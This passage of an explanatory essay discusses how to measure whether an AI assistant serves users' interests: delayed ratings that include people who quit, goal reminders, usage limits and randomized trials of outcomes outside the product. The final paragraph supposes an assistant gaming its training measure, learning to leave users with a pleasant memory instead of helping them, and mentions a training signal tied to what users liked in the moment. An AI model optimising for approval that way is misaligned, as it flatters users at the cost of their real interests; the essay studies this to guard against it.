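| Outcomes outside the product | Trials are large and slow, and need personal data | Measure many outcomes and publish the ones that improved |

In a delayed rating, users say whether the last month's use was worth their time, after the appeal of any single conversation has faded. The company must include people who quit. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant and 60 are still using it a month later. If 54 of those 60 say it was worthwhile, the company can report 90% approval. If only 10 of the 40 who left agree, approval among everyone who started is 64%.

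Satisfaction ratings are more informative when researchers compare them with session length. In the two-selves model, if satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the product is probably both valuable and hard to stop using.

Requiring users to choose between "on" and "off" keeps inaction from determining the setting, so their use of an assistant is better evidence of what they prefer. It doesn't show whether that preference serves their interests, because someone who wishes she used the assistant less may still give in to temptation and pick "on" every time.

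Reminding users of their goals addresses that second gap. On Sunday, an assistant could ask users what they want from it that week and how much time they would like to spend. On Wednesday, it could show half of them their answers. If those users stop sooner than the others, some of the others' use is probably against their own plans. A neutral pause can serve the same purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if many people leave straight after a break, they had been staying on impulse.

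A company has a reason not to make tools that limit use too effective, since the limits in the social media experiment cut use by 16%. Allcott and colleagues note that most limits built into phones let people override them immediately. Companies may allow this for users' convenience, but it also makes the limits easy to ignore.

Outcomes outside the product come closest to showing whether an assistant serves people's interests. Researchers could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and check whether they repaired a quarrel, slept better or passed an exam without help. The effects may be small. Paying people to cut their social media use raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A trial would need about 1,900 people per group to detect an effect of that size, according to the formula for advertising experiments.

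Someone also has to decide which outcomes count, and if the developer does, it can again be accused of paternalism. For example, a company that scores its assistant by how often users apologize has decided that users should apologize. It could instead let participants name the outcomes they care about before the trial begins. Publishing that list in advance would also make it harder for the company to report only favorable results.

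Any of these measures would become much less useful if developers trained models to score well on it. An assistant trained on delayed ratings might learn to leave users with a good memory of the conversation rather than to help them. A developer could guard against this by using delayed ratings in training and outside outcomes only to check the result. In April 2025, OpenAI's new training signal and its A/B tests both depended on what users liked at the time, so the tests were a poor check on the training.
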